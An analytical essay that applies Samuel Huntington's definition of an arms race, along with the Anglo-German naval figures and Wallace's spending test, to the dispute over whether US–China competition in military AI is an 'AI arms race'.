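# Huntington's definition of an arms race and the dispute over an "AI arms race"

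## What Huntington meant by an arms race

In everyday speech, an arms race is any contest in which rivals build up weapons against each other. The Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) defined the term more narrowly in *Arms Races*. His definition matters again because analysts disagree about whether the United States and China are in an arms race over artificial intelligence (AI), and the answer depends a good deal on the definition used.

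Huntington started from two conflicting maxims: a state that wants peace should prepare for war, and arms races inevitably end in war. He thought each was true under some conditions, so he asked when an arms race leads to war and when it takes the place of war. He was writing twelve years into the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and he came to think that one kind of race might be a good way for the two to compete, given the alternatives.

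### The definition and what it leaves out

Huntington defines an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or two coalitions, "resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears". The increase can be in quantity or quality, so a state that replaces its old guns with better ones has increased its armaments even if neither its army nor its spending grows. He sets no minimum speed, unlike Michael Wallace, whose 1979 test depends on how fast military spending grows. "Peacetime" excludes arming by states while they are fighting each other.

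In Huntington's definition, an arms race can result from either mutual fear or conflicting purposes. Mutual fear drives what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe. Such a race can occur even if neither side wants anything the other has. "Conflicting purposes" covers a state that wants to change the balance of power and arms to do so.

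The strictest requirement in Huntington's definition is that the buildup be "competitive", meaning that each side is reacting to the other. The United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s, apparently without regard to what any other power was doing, so Huntington does not count that expansion as part of a race. Governments also buy arms to help industry, to reduce unemployment, or because they believe they need a certain force regardless of what others have. These purchases do not make a race either. Totals of ships or money are therefore not enough to identify a race. One also has to know something about why each government is arming, and governments are not always candid about their reasons.

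Huntington also limits an arms race to two sides. He considers a "general" race among many powers a fallacy, because either the powers are arming for separate reasons or they are in several two-sided races. In Europe before 1914, for example, he sees one race between Britain and Germany at sea and another between France and Germany on land. A side can be a coalition, as France and Russia were against Britain from 1884.

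The Anglo-German naval race, which Huntington dates from 1898 to 1912, meets every part of the definition. Germany, under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, began building a battle fleet to constrain Britain. Britain built more battleships in response, each government watched the other's programme, and the two countries were at peace throughout.

### What a race needs

According to Huntington, arms races were rare before 1789 because several conditions were missing. One such condition is that states balance each other's power with their own arms instead of with alliances. Where many roughly equal states keep changing partners, as the cities of Renaissance Italy did, no single hostility lasts long enough to sustain a race. The pressure to arm is greatest when two states or blocs direct their grievances at each other and no third power can shift the balance between them. The Anglo-German race fits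 this pattern only in part, because Britain outbuilt Germany but also settled its quarrels with France and Russia.

An arms race also requires existing forces to be the main measure of power. In the seventeenth century rulers competed for bullion and in the eighteenth for territory, because with these they could raise armies later. By the late nineteenth century wars had become so total that the arms a state held on the first day did much to decide the outcome. States also needed the means to add to those arms. A sailing ship of 1850 was little different from one of 1650, and a navy could build a ship in a few months and use it for most of a century. Steam, iron, mass production and conscription gave states the means to keep adding to their forces.

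A state can want a fixed quantity of arms, or it can want a certain strength relative to its rival's, which Huntington calls a ratio-goal. If every state had fixed goals, there would be no arms races. Britain had both kinds of goal for its navy. It based its number of capital ships, the largest warships, on what its rivals had, and its number of cruisers on the needs of the empire. Most challengers aim at parity or superiority. Tirpitz at first aimed lower, at a fleet just strong enough that Britain could not fight it without exposing itself to the French and Russian navies. The plan failed when German shipbuilding drove Britain towards France and Russia. Huntington thinks that governments professing fixed goals are, more often than not, hiding a ratio-goal from their rivals or hiding from themselves the need to compete.

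The two sides' forces must also be able to fight each other, which rules out a race between one side's army divisions and the other's battleships. Usually the forces are similar, as with the two battle fleets in the North Sea, but they can be complementary, like bombers on one side and the fighters that defend against them on the other. Complementary forces are harder to compare because an observer learns little from counting them.

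Finally, each side needs some knowledge of the other's strength, but that knowledge can be inaccurate. In 1909 British ministers ordered four extra battleships because of a groundless suspicion that Germany was building faster than it had announced. In 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French thought the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

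### Two conclusions about war

Huntington's first conclusion is that war is more likely early in an arms race than late. A race begins when one state, the challenger, sets out to change a balance it had previously accepted. The other state can look for allies, build up its own arms, attack before the balance shifts, or do nothing. He thinks peace remains possible after either of the first two responses, but the last two make war virtually inevitable. Doing nothing is dangerous because the challenged state tends to recognize the threat late and rearm in a panic, as Britain and France did in the 1930s, when the challenger already has a lead and a reason to use it. If the rivals get past this stage, yearly increases in arms become regular and expected, and a moving balance replaces the old fixed one.

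Tirpitz spoke of a "danger zone" through which the young German fleet would have to pass while Britain could still destroy it. Some highly placed people in Britain talked of attacking the fleet, but the government never seriously considered it. By 1912 even Tirpitz had accepted a British lead of 16 to 10 in capital ships.

Huntington's second conclusion is that a quantitative race is more likely than a qualitative one to end definitively in war, an arms agreement or victory for one side. In a quantitative race, each side adds more of the forces it already has. The state with more money and determination pulls ahead and rarely loses its lead, so the other must accept defeat or fight while it still can. The race also diverts a growing share of money and men from civilian life. Governments win public support for this by stirring up hostility to the rival, and in time the public may find the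 strain worse than the risk of war.

In a qualitative race, each side replaces its existing forces with new and more effective kinds. Huntington compares this to a series of sprints, and a quantitative race to a marathon. Each new weapon makes the old ones less valuable, so the state with more of them loses more. Huntington's example is the *Dreadnought*, a battleship armed throughout with heavy guns. Admiral Sir John Fisher proposed it to the Royal Navy in 1904, and it made all earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's. Britain led Germany by 63 to 26 in the older ships, but by 1908 it had authorised twelve of the new type, called Dreadnoughts, to Germany's nine. Huntington argues that Fisher was still right to go ahead, because other navies were about to build such ships. Britain then outbuilt Germany again, and the German Dreadnought force never exceeded 64 percent of the British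 one.

Huntington gives little weight to the fear that a rival will win by a sudden breakthrough. He argues that separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time, and that a new weapon takes years to produce in quantity, which gives the other side time to copy it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after. This argument relies on slow production, so it would be much weaker for a weapon that its inventor could field in quantity within weeks.

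Huntington concluded that treaties limiting numbers make war less likely, while treaties limiting innovation make it more likely because they push rivals back into competing on numbers. Many supporters of disarmament disliked this advice. He added that both conclusions assume the two states have roughly equal grievances against each other.

### The naval budgets

Huntington says that states in a quantitative race must decide how much to spend on arms, while states in a qualitative race must decide how soon to replace old ones. Budgets should therefore hold steady in a qualitative race unless a state tries to keep both old and new forces. His evidence is mostly British. Naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships, and from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, while Dreadnoughts were coming in.

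The second series stops at a convenient year. Hansard (1914), the official record of debates in Parliament, gives the navy's actual spending for each year, which rose by about half from £32.2 million in 1908–09 to an estimated £48.8 million in 1913–14. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had earlier given Parliament separate figures for new ships and their guns in both countries (Hansard, 1911).

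| Year | British navy, all spending (£ million) | British new ships and guns (£ million) | German new ships and guns (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904–05 | 36.9 | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| 1906–07 | 31.5 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| 1908–09 | 32.2 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| 1909–10 | 35.7 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| 1910–11 | 40.4 | 14.7 (probable) | 11.4 (probable) |
| 1911–12 | 42.4 | 17.6 (estimate) | 11.7 (estimate) |

The German figures are awkward for Huntington, who cites only the British ones. Between 1904–05 and 1908–09, British spending on new ships fell by a third, while German spending on them rose by more than four-fifths. New weapons were also only part of the reason for Britain's saving. Brown (1989) points out in *The Surface Fleets of World War I* that the British navy had been economising by running down its stores, and by 1909 it could not run them down any further.

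Huntington could reply that once both navies had Dreadnoughts, they were racing to accumulate them, and he expects a race in numbers to be expensive. Another of McKenna's answers, also in Hansard (1911), helps his case. Counting works paid for with loans and leaving out the interest, Britain spent £39.6 million in 1904–05 and expected to spend £39.3 million in 1910–11, so on that measure the rise had only roughly reversed the earlier fall. But Huntington himself says that every new weapon starts a fresh race to accumulate it. If so, a change of weapons may be cheap while it is happening and expensive soon afterwards, and a claim about qualitative races as a whole cannot be based only on the cheap years.

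The ironclad figures have a different weakness, which is that the low figure is for 1867, after the race had ended by Huntington's own dates of 1840 to 1866. In March 1861, during the race, the Admiralty asked Parliament for £12.0 million, according to Hansard, which is not far below the 1859 level. Lambert (1998), in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, argues that the French challenge effectively ended in December 1861, when Napoleon III's government gave up raising extra funds without consulting the legislature. He also finds that Britain spent most of the additional money it raised on forts to protect its dockyards and on an active policy outside Europe. Some of the fall in naval spending therefore probably reflects France's withdrawal from the race.

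Huntington's third example is the American military budget, which dropped after 1953 as the services adopted nuclear weapons. The Korean War ended that year, so the budget would surely have dropped even without nuclear weapons.

The other half of the claim, that races in numbers cost more, seems better supported. When Britain's mainly quantitative race with France and Russia began, its naval spending rose from an average of £10.6 million a year over the four years to March 1885 to £14.7 million in 1885–86, according to Hansard. The estimate for the following year was lower, however, at £12.9 million.

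### Thirteen races and the later tests

Huntington based his conclusions on thirteen races, and he admitted that the choice of cases and dates might look arbitrary. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987 without its footnotes and added boxes of commentary. The list of races below is Huntington's, but the outcomes in the last column are the judgement of the reprint's editors, who drew partly on work by Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University.

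| Rivals | Arms | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Britain | naval | 1840–1866 | petered out |
| France and Germany | land | 1874–1894 | petered out |
| Britain against France and Russia | naval | 1884–1904 | petered out |
| Argentina and Chile | naval | 1890–1902 | agreement |
| Britain and Germany | naval | 1898–1912 | petered out |
| France and Germany | land | 1911–1914 | war |
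| Britain and United States | naval | 1916–1930 | agreement |
| Japan and United States | naval | 1916–1922 | agreement |
| France and Germany | land | 1934–1939 | war |
| Soviet Union and Germany | land | 1934–1941 | war |
| Germany and Britain | air | 1934–1939 | war |
| United States and Japan | naval | 1934–1941 | war |
| Soviet Union and United States | nuclear | from 1946 | still running in 1987 |

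Huntington's list gives his first conclusion less support than it first appears to. All five races that ended in war did so within seven years, and none of the seven that lasted longer ended in war. But four of the five belong to the Second World War and began in the same year, so the five races led to only two wars. The result also depends on how the races are dated. If the two Franco-German land races before 1914 were one race with a pause, then a forty-year race ended in war. Britain and Germany also went to war two years after their race had supposedly petered out. The German figures support Huntington's dating of that race, since the navy estimates rose only from £22.0 million for 1911–12, in Hansard (1912), to £23.4 million for 1914–15, in Hansard (1914). But British spending kept rising after 1912.

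The second conclusion has less evidence behind it. No completed race on the list was qualitative from start to finish. The nearest is the Anglo-French naval race, which began in 1841 with France adding seamen and moved on to steam and then to iron. It ended about as definitely as a race can, with Britain back at its old lead of three to two. Huntington chose the thirteen cases by hand and had no comparison group of rivals who did not race, so the cases can suggest and illustrate a theory but do little to confirm it.

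Later scholars worked with more cases and disagreed about what to count. Smith (1980), in *Arms Race Instability and War*, found that arms racing had preceded half of the interstate wars in a standard list, and that some races had ended peacefully. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, said that identifying cases was a fundamental problem that still needed attention, and wondered whether "arms race" was mainly a metaphor. He noted that states that think they may fight each other will naturally arm, so some overlap between races and wars proves little. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, used several rival measures of arms races and several sets of disputes, and found each time that disputes were more likely to escalate to war where states had been arming. This is good evidence that arming and war are correlated, but it does not show whether one causes the other,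 and it does not test Huntington's distinction between quantitative and qualitative arms races.

*The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (Jennings 1974), written by a US Army colonel at the National War College, put numbers on Huntington's definition in order to test it. A quantitative race required armaments to grow by an average of at least 5 percent a year for three years or more, with a matching increase on the other side and rising fear. A qualitative race required radically new weapons to replace the old about every five years. Jennings then charted spending, troops and nuclear forces from 1945 to 1973, and used American opinion polls to measure fear.

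By these rules the two powers ran an intense quantitative race from 1949 to 1953, none from 1955 to 1960, and possibly a moderate one from 1961 to 1968. The qualitative race was more continuous, with six revolutionary changes in long-range nuclear forces in 28 years. As the qualitative race became dominant, the two sides moved towards parity and American fear of war declined, much as Huntington had predicted. Defence budgets fit his predictions less closely. Excluding the costs of the Korean and Vietnam wars, American spending stayed roughly level after 1953, but Soviet spending kept rising.

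Jennings rightly called his support for the theory qualified. He chose the thresholds himself and acknowledged that they were arbitrary. Other things could explain the calm, including the Soviet need to keep forces on the Chinese border and each superpower's ability to destroy the other. It is impossible to separate the effect of innovation from the effect of nuclear weapons by studying a single race. He also could not find a pure example of either kind of race. Around 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Jennings counted these missiles under both headings because they were a new kind of weapon and also quickly multiplied the number of warheads.

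## Why Roff and Scharre say there is no AI arms race

People with opposing aims use the phrase "AI arms race". In 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers used it in an open letter warning against autonomous weapons. In 2020, Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes both and thinks both are wrong about the kind of competition under way. Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. His argument builds on a broader version that Heather Roff, a University of Cambridge researcher, made two years earlier.

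### Roff's objection

Roff's article "The frame problem: The AI 'arms race' isn't one" appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019. In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, the editor's introduction to the same issue, Mecklin writes that AI is many technologies, which classify, optimise or predict, and that most of their uses are probably not military. In the passage Mecklin quotes, Roff argues that countries are competing in research, adoption and deployment across whole economies as well as in warfare, and that such a competition "is not really an arms race". She warns that describing it in military terms could lead governments to adopt policies that "escalate rivalry between states and increase the likelihood of actual conflict".

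Roff does not define an arms race in the passage or rely on Huntington's or Wallace's definition. The argument uses the ordinary meaning of "arms", which is enough to show that most of what people call AI competition is not an arms race. A hospital that buys software to read scans is not arming, even if a government subsidised the software to beat China.

A competition can be much larger than an arms race and still contain one. The Cold War was also a contest between economies and ideologies, but it included a nuclear arms race. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that US–China technology competition is not an arms race because it "entails far more than building arms", but this doesn't rule out an arms race within that competition. Roff herself includes warfare in her list of AI's uses. To show that there is no AI arms race, one has to look at military AI separately from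 civilian uses.

Someone can reject the label and still worry about China. Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace whom Mecklin also quotes, agreed in the same issue that AI competition is not in itself an arms race. She thought people worried about an arms race should worry more that Chinese technological supremacy could disrupt the existing world order.

### Scharre's spending test

Scharre, like Roff, begins by describing AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a tank. He accepts that countries may be in a technology race to adopt it, and he thinks the stakes are high. Between 1830 and 1890, income per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia, which did not. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900,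 while China's fell from about a third to 6 percent, and military power shifted accordingly. Scharre therefore expects the largest long-term advantages from AI to come through civilian productivity. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge, made much the same case in July.

Unlike Roff, Scharre then deals with military uses of AI separately. Armed forces are trying to put AI into weapons, so he needs a way to tell an arms race from ordinary modernisation, and he takes one from the political scientist Michael Wallace.

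Wallace's 1979 article, "Arms Races and Escalation", tested statistically whether arms races make disputes more likely to end in war. To measure arms races across many pairs of states, he smoothed each side's rate of growth in military spending and multiplied the two rates. The result is high only if both sides were expanding fast at the same time. By this measure, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race escalated to war, compared with 3 of the 71 other disputes.

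Wallace's definition, as Scharre describes it, requires the military spending of two or more states to grow at abnormal rates at the same time. This growth must result from military competition between them, not from domestic causes. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 20 or 25. By this test, a state that modernises its forces to compete with a particular rival is not in an arms race until its spending grows abnormally fast.

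Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about comparable strength and interdependent policies, but not the one about spending. He cites an estimate by Bloomberg Government, a research service, that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. He admits that the estimate is crude, since nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships. Private companies spend far more, but he argues that including their spending would weaken the case for an *arms* race, because most of it does not go into weapons.

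The 0.7 percent is a share of one year's budget, while Wallace's test is about growth, so the figure alone doesn't settle the question. But for AI alone to raise a $700 billion budget by 10 percent, the Pentagon would have had to spend an extra $70 billion in a single year, fourteen times its total spending on AI research. Scharre gives no figure for China, but he doesn't need one, because the test requires both rivals' spending to be growing abnormally fast. His conclusion therefore follows for 2020 if one accepts Wallace's test, though the argument doesn't cover later budgets.

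### How much weight the test can bear

Scharre calls Wallace's the "traditional definition", but acknowledges in a note that there are others. The note lists work by Colin Gray, Theresa Smith, Michael Altfeld, Paul Diehl, and Toby Rider with two colleagues, but not Huntington. Gray's 1971 definition describes adversaries who are "increasing or improving their armaments at a rapid rate" while shaping their forces with each other's behaviour in mind. It sets no numerical threshold and counts improvement as well as growth. Scharre says that some definitions use different thresholds from Wallace's and some have no clear threshold, but that rapid growth in spending or forces above the normal level is a common criterion. He is probably right about that literature, much of which consists of statistical studies that needed something to count, but Huntington's definition sets no minimum speed.

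Altfeld commented on Wallace's article, and Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised how Wallace coded his cases and built his index, then tried to replicate the result. According to *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, critics attacked both the index and the sample of disputes. They mainly disputed whether arms races lead to war, so their objections do not refute the 10 percent threshold, but they do make it hard to treat Wallace's measure as the settled meaning of "arms race".

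Scholars count spending because motives are hard to observe. In a study of Greece and Turkey, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou call it a "mutual military buildup" when two states expand their forces at the same time, and an arms race only if we know that competition between them is the cause. Spending figures can help identify periods worth examining, but researchers then have to read what the decision-makers wrote and said.

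Spending figures can also fail to show a race. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government set out to acquire two dreadnoughts. Greece ordered its own, but the Ottoman ships were due first, and the Greek prime minister and a senior general began seriously exploring whether to attack before those ships arrived. The First World War began before any attack, and Britain confiscated the Ottoman ships. Nioutsikos and colleagues call this a clear case of a qualitative race, yet some earlier statistical work had found no mutual buildup between the two countries at any point in their history.

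Even the Anglo-German naval race, which Scharre names as a classic example, does not clearly meet the 10 percent threshold. After an earlier fall, British naval spending grew by an average of just under 9 percent a year before inflation in the five years from 1908–09, according to figures in Hansard, and passed 10 percent in 1909–10 and 1910–11. Wallace's test covers all military spending, so the total would have grown as fast only if the army's budget had too. If military AI fails such a strict test, that shows that AI has not caused a surge in defence spending, but many readers will take "there is no AI arms race" to mean more than that.

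### A security dilemma instead

Scharre thinks the competition can be harmful, but he prefers to call it a security dilemma rather than an arms race. He takes his definition of a security dilemma from the political scientist Robert Jervis. He also takes a caution from another political scientist, Charles Glaser, that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter the rival from attacking. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and both end up where they started or worse off.

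Countries can end up worse off if their competition changes the character of war. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared that France was doing so. Gas increased suffering on both sides without giving either much military advantage. He fears that AI could have a similar effect by making war faster. If one side lets machines make decisions because they are quicker, the other may feel compelled to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Commanders could eventually become unable to follow the fighting closely enough to limit or stop it.

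Scharre compares military competition in speed with financial markets, where trading algorithms that act in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Market regulators can halt trading automatically when prices move too far. States at war have no regulator, so they would have to agree on any similar safeguard themselves. Scharre is willing to call this dynamic an "arms race in speed", borrowing the phrase from biologists, who use it for predators and prey that keep evolving in response to each other. He acknowledges that this is not the traditional meaning in security studies. The concession is still odd given his article's title, and it suggests that he objects more to a claim about budgets than to the idea that each side's moves drive the other's.

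He also worries that armed forces will put AI systems into service before testing them properly. Militaries already tolerate a good deal of risk. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

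The Osprey is good evidence that haste leads organisations to skip tests, but weaker evidence that foreign rivalry has that effect, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre infers that fear of China would have the same effect as fear of losing funding. This is plausible, but in 2021 he had no military AI accident to support it.

Two states in a security dilemma may also be in an arms race. Scharre describes the security dilemma as the more general concept, and a state can respond to one by racing. Huntington names mutual fear, which drives a security dilemma, as one of the two causes of arms races.

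Scharre still held this position in October 2025, when he told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview for the non-profit 80,000 Hours that the competition is "clearly not an arms race" in the strict scholarly sense. He again cited a Bloomberg estimate, by then a few years old, that AI made up about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. "That's not even a priority," he said, suggesting that the real priority was the Joint Strike Fighter, the F-35. He also said that academics define an arms race as above-normal defence spending driven by competition between two countries. This claim is stronger than the one in his 2021 article, which acknowledged that some definitions have no clear threshold, and it leaves out Huntington's definition.

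Scharre made a newer argument in the interview, describing an "adoption competition" between militaries. He assumed a gap of six to twelve months between the leading American and Chinese laboratories, and said the US military was, charitably, five years behind the frontier in using their technology. If so, a one-year lead in the laboratory makes no difference on the battlefield, and the advantage goes to whichever military reorganises itself better. In an earlier interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, he explained why adoption is slow. Defence budgets are set largely by inertia, and the Pentagon's share of the world's research and development spending has fallen from 36 percent in 1960 to about 3 percent, so it now has to bring in technology from private firms. Supporters of the arms race label use the same fact to argue that military budgets are the wrong place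 to look for a race.

### Does the label do harm?

Roff and Scharre both think that calling the competition an arms race is dangerous as well as inaccurate. In *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre wrote that the arms race narrative "introduces significant new risks", and in 2021 he advised governments to avoid arms race talk because it might encourage other states to take shortcuts on testing. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, objects to the broader idea of an AI race on similar grounds, arguing that the metaphor rewards speed over caution and implies a finish line that does not exist. It adds that a country racing ahead often speeds up its competitors because AI knowledge leaks so readily.

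*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, 2022) provides the best historical evidence for the worry. In the late 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental missiles and pressed for a crash programme to catch up. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. By then the programme had helped create a situation in which a president has minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack.

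Their other case is the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who pushed for the Manhattan Project did so because they feared a German bomb, but in June 1942 Hitler had decided against a crash programme. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to go ahead given what they knew, but argue that better intelligence could have reduced the need for the project and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons. They also expect such mistakes to be especially likely with AI, because software is harder for outsiders to verify than missiles and a state can fake progress fairly easily.

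Both cases show that a false belief about a rival's strength can start an expensive and dangerous buildup. They are weaker evidence about the effect of calling a contest an arms race. The Americans who believed in a missile gap had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and an accurate count would have corrected them whatever they called the contest. Talk of a race seems likely to make officials more willing to believe alarming estimates, but neither case isolates that effect. Belfield and Ruhl also say that some sprints are justified, and underestimating a rival has done harm too, as Britain and France found in the 1930s.

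Whether the label does harm is a separate question from whether it is true. The British ministers who were alarmed by German shipbuilding in 1909 were wrong about the numbers, but they were in a real arms race. The missile gap was also a mistake, made during the Soviet–American nuclear competition, which Scharre himself counts as a classic arms race. If the United States and China were in an arms race over AI, it might still be wise for their officials not to say so in public. A false description might also do no damage. Scharre's advice about what governments should say could be right even if his spending test is wrong.

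The label is also hard to get rid of. In December 2025, Scharre's own think tank listed his interview on *Defense One Radio, Ep. 200* (2025) with the phrase "Explains the Global AI Arms Race" in the title.

### The same premise against arms control

Roff and Scharre want to reduce tensions, but the claim that AI is not a weapon can also be used to argue for speeding up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) do this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published in July 2026. They call treating AI as a class of weapons a "category error". Arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, but AI, they argue, is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, engineers and electricity. They conclude that the United States should deny these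 inputs to China as far as it can and itself go "as quickly as possible". Scharre starts from nearly the same premise but recommends codes of conduct and other cooperative measures to reduce the risks.

The paper does not keep to its premise. The section that makes the argument also refers to "artificial intelligence-based arms", and the conclusion calls for American superiority in "the weaponization of AI". According to a closing note, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the argument section, and the two authors edited it.

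The premise also doesn't support their conclusion. Chemistry is a general-purpose science, yet nearly every state has joined a treaty that bans chemical weapons. Dodge and Hochberg make a better argument when they say that compliance would be hard to verify. The same model can be used to write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in what the other side owns. A treaty would face this problem even if everyone agreed to call AI a weapon.

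## The case that AI competition is an arms race

Many more people use the phrase "AI arms race" than argue that it is accurate. Geist (2016) did argue this in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, a reply to campaigners who hoped a ban on autonomous weapons would keep AI from becoming a new field of military competition. He thought the long connection between AI research and defence meant that a race was already well under way. He also thought a ban would cover too little, because some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select or attack targets themselves.

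This history is good evidence against the view that AI is a civilian technology that armies have only recently discovered. But it doesn't show that any two states are arming against each other, because armed forces can support a science for decades without reacting to a rival. Crispin Rovere took Geist's side in a February 2020 article in *The National Interest*, an American foreign policy magazine, titled "Explained: The Artificial Intelligence Race is an Arms Race".

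### What officials mean by a race

American officials usually say "race" rather than "arms race". The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and made global dominance the goal, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, which quotes similar language from Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, both parties supported keeping America's lead, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Two weeks later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks publicly expressed concern that China was eroding that lead, as Quaggin reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else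 would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

Most of these people were talking about the whole economy, and often about a particular bill, and none was trying to show that the competition meets a definition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) describes how supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law. CEPA says that declarations of an arms race are usually political rhetoric, meant to win more spending, criticise whoever is in office or gain support for measures against some danger. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, called for more investment in AI in 2018 even while saying that there might be an AI arms race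 but the United States was not yet in it.

The Pentagon's current AI strategy is more relevant because it deals only with military AI. Secretary Pete Hegseth issued it on 9 January 2026 as a memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He describes military AI as a race several times, but uses the words "AI arms race" only once, in a paragraph where he tells programme managers to buy systems with replaceable parts. He assumes there is a race and doesn't argue for calling it an arms race.

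Opponents of racing use the label too. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, attributes the belief in an AI arms race to "many national security elites". He also says himself that the United States, China and other countries are racing to develop military AI, and he wants them to agree on limits.

These statements are weak evidence that AI competition is an arms race, but they have some value because Huntington's definition depends on why governments arm. A senior official who cites a rival's progress as the reason has at least stated a motive.

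### An argument from Huntington's essay

Huntington's essay supports the "arms race" label better than Geist's history does. But Huntington was writing about battleships and missiles, so applying his definition to AI is an interpretation he might not have agreed with.

Roff and Scharre both stress that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Steam was a general-purpose technology too, and steam warships were at the centre of the Anglo-French naval race, the first on Huntington's list. The arms in that race were the ships, not the engines, and the arms in an AI race would likewise be the forces that armies and navies build or rebuild around AI. Huntington says that the "forms of military force" replaced in a qualitative race are "normally" weapons systems, so they could also include the kind of software Geist had in mind, such as a system that helps commanders plan an attack.

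A state can also pay for new forces by retiring old ones, and under Huntington's definition the improvement counts even if the budget stays flat. The case that AI competition is an arms race therefore doesn't depend on his further claim about budgets, which the British and German naval figures only partly support.

Huntington also observed that a race usually centres on one kind of force, the kind with which each side can best harm the other. Totals can hide the balance in that kind of force. In 1858 Britain had 35 sailing ships of the line, the battleships of the day, and France had 10, but each had 29 driven by steam. Britain led by 64 to 39 overall, even though France had caught up in the ships that mattered most.

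A total defence budget is an even cruder measure. By Scharre's figures for 2020, military AI spending would have had to rise fifteenfold in one year, from $5 billion to $75 billion, to lift the $700 billion total by the 10 percent threshold in Wallace's growth test. If AI spending started at 1 percent of the budget, as Scharre later estimated, it would still have had to rise elevenfold.

Suppose instead that AI spending doubled every year while everything else in the budget stayed the same, after inflation.

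| Year | Military AI ($ billion) | Everything else ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 695 | 700 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 695 | 705 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 695 | 715 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 40 | 695 | 735 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80 | 695 | 775 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 160 | 695 | 855 | 10.3% |

The total would not grow by 10 percent until the fifth year, when AI spending would be 32 times its starting level. If the Pentagon paid for AI by cutting other programmes, the total would never grow, even though AI would take nearly a quarter of a $700 billion budget by the fifth year. A test based on total spending would therefore miss even a very fast buildup for years.

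Part of the cost also falls outside the defence budget. North American companies invested between $15 billion and $23 billion in AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes, according to CNAS (2018). Hegseth's memo includes a plan to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI. Scharre correctly replies that most of this money does not go into weapons, but private development doesn't rule out a race. Huntington notes that before the First World War private firms did most weapons development and sold to any state that would buy.

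This reconstruction has two weak points. First, a qualitative race requires states to replace their forces, and a Pentagon that spends 1 percent of its budget on AI may not be replacing much. Software can change what an existing aircraft or command post does at little cost, so the share of spending probably understates the change, but the budget alone doesn't show by how much.

AI is also not one kind of force. Armed forces use it in drones, intelligence, logistics and planning, while Huntington's races were about something more specific. He also says that every race is "initially and fundamentally" quantitative, because it begins when two states want different ratios of strength in the decisive force. It's hard to say what ratio the United States and China could be disputing in AI. A supporter of the label could answer that the dispute is about the military balance as a whole and that AI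 is its latest phase, as steam was for Britain and France. That seems the best answer available, but it changes the claim. The arms race would then be between the American and Chinese armed forces, and "AI arms race" would be the name for one phase of it.

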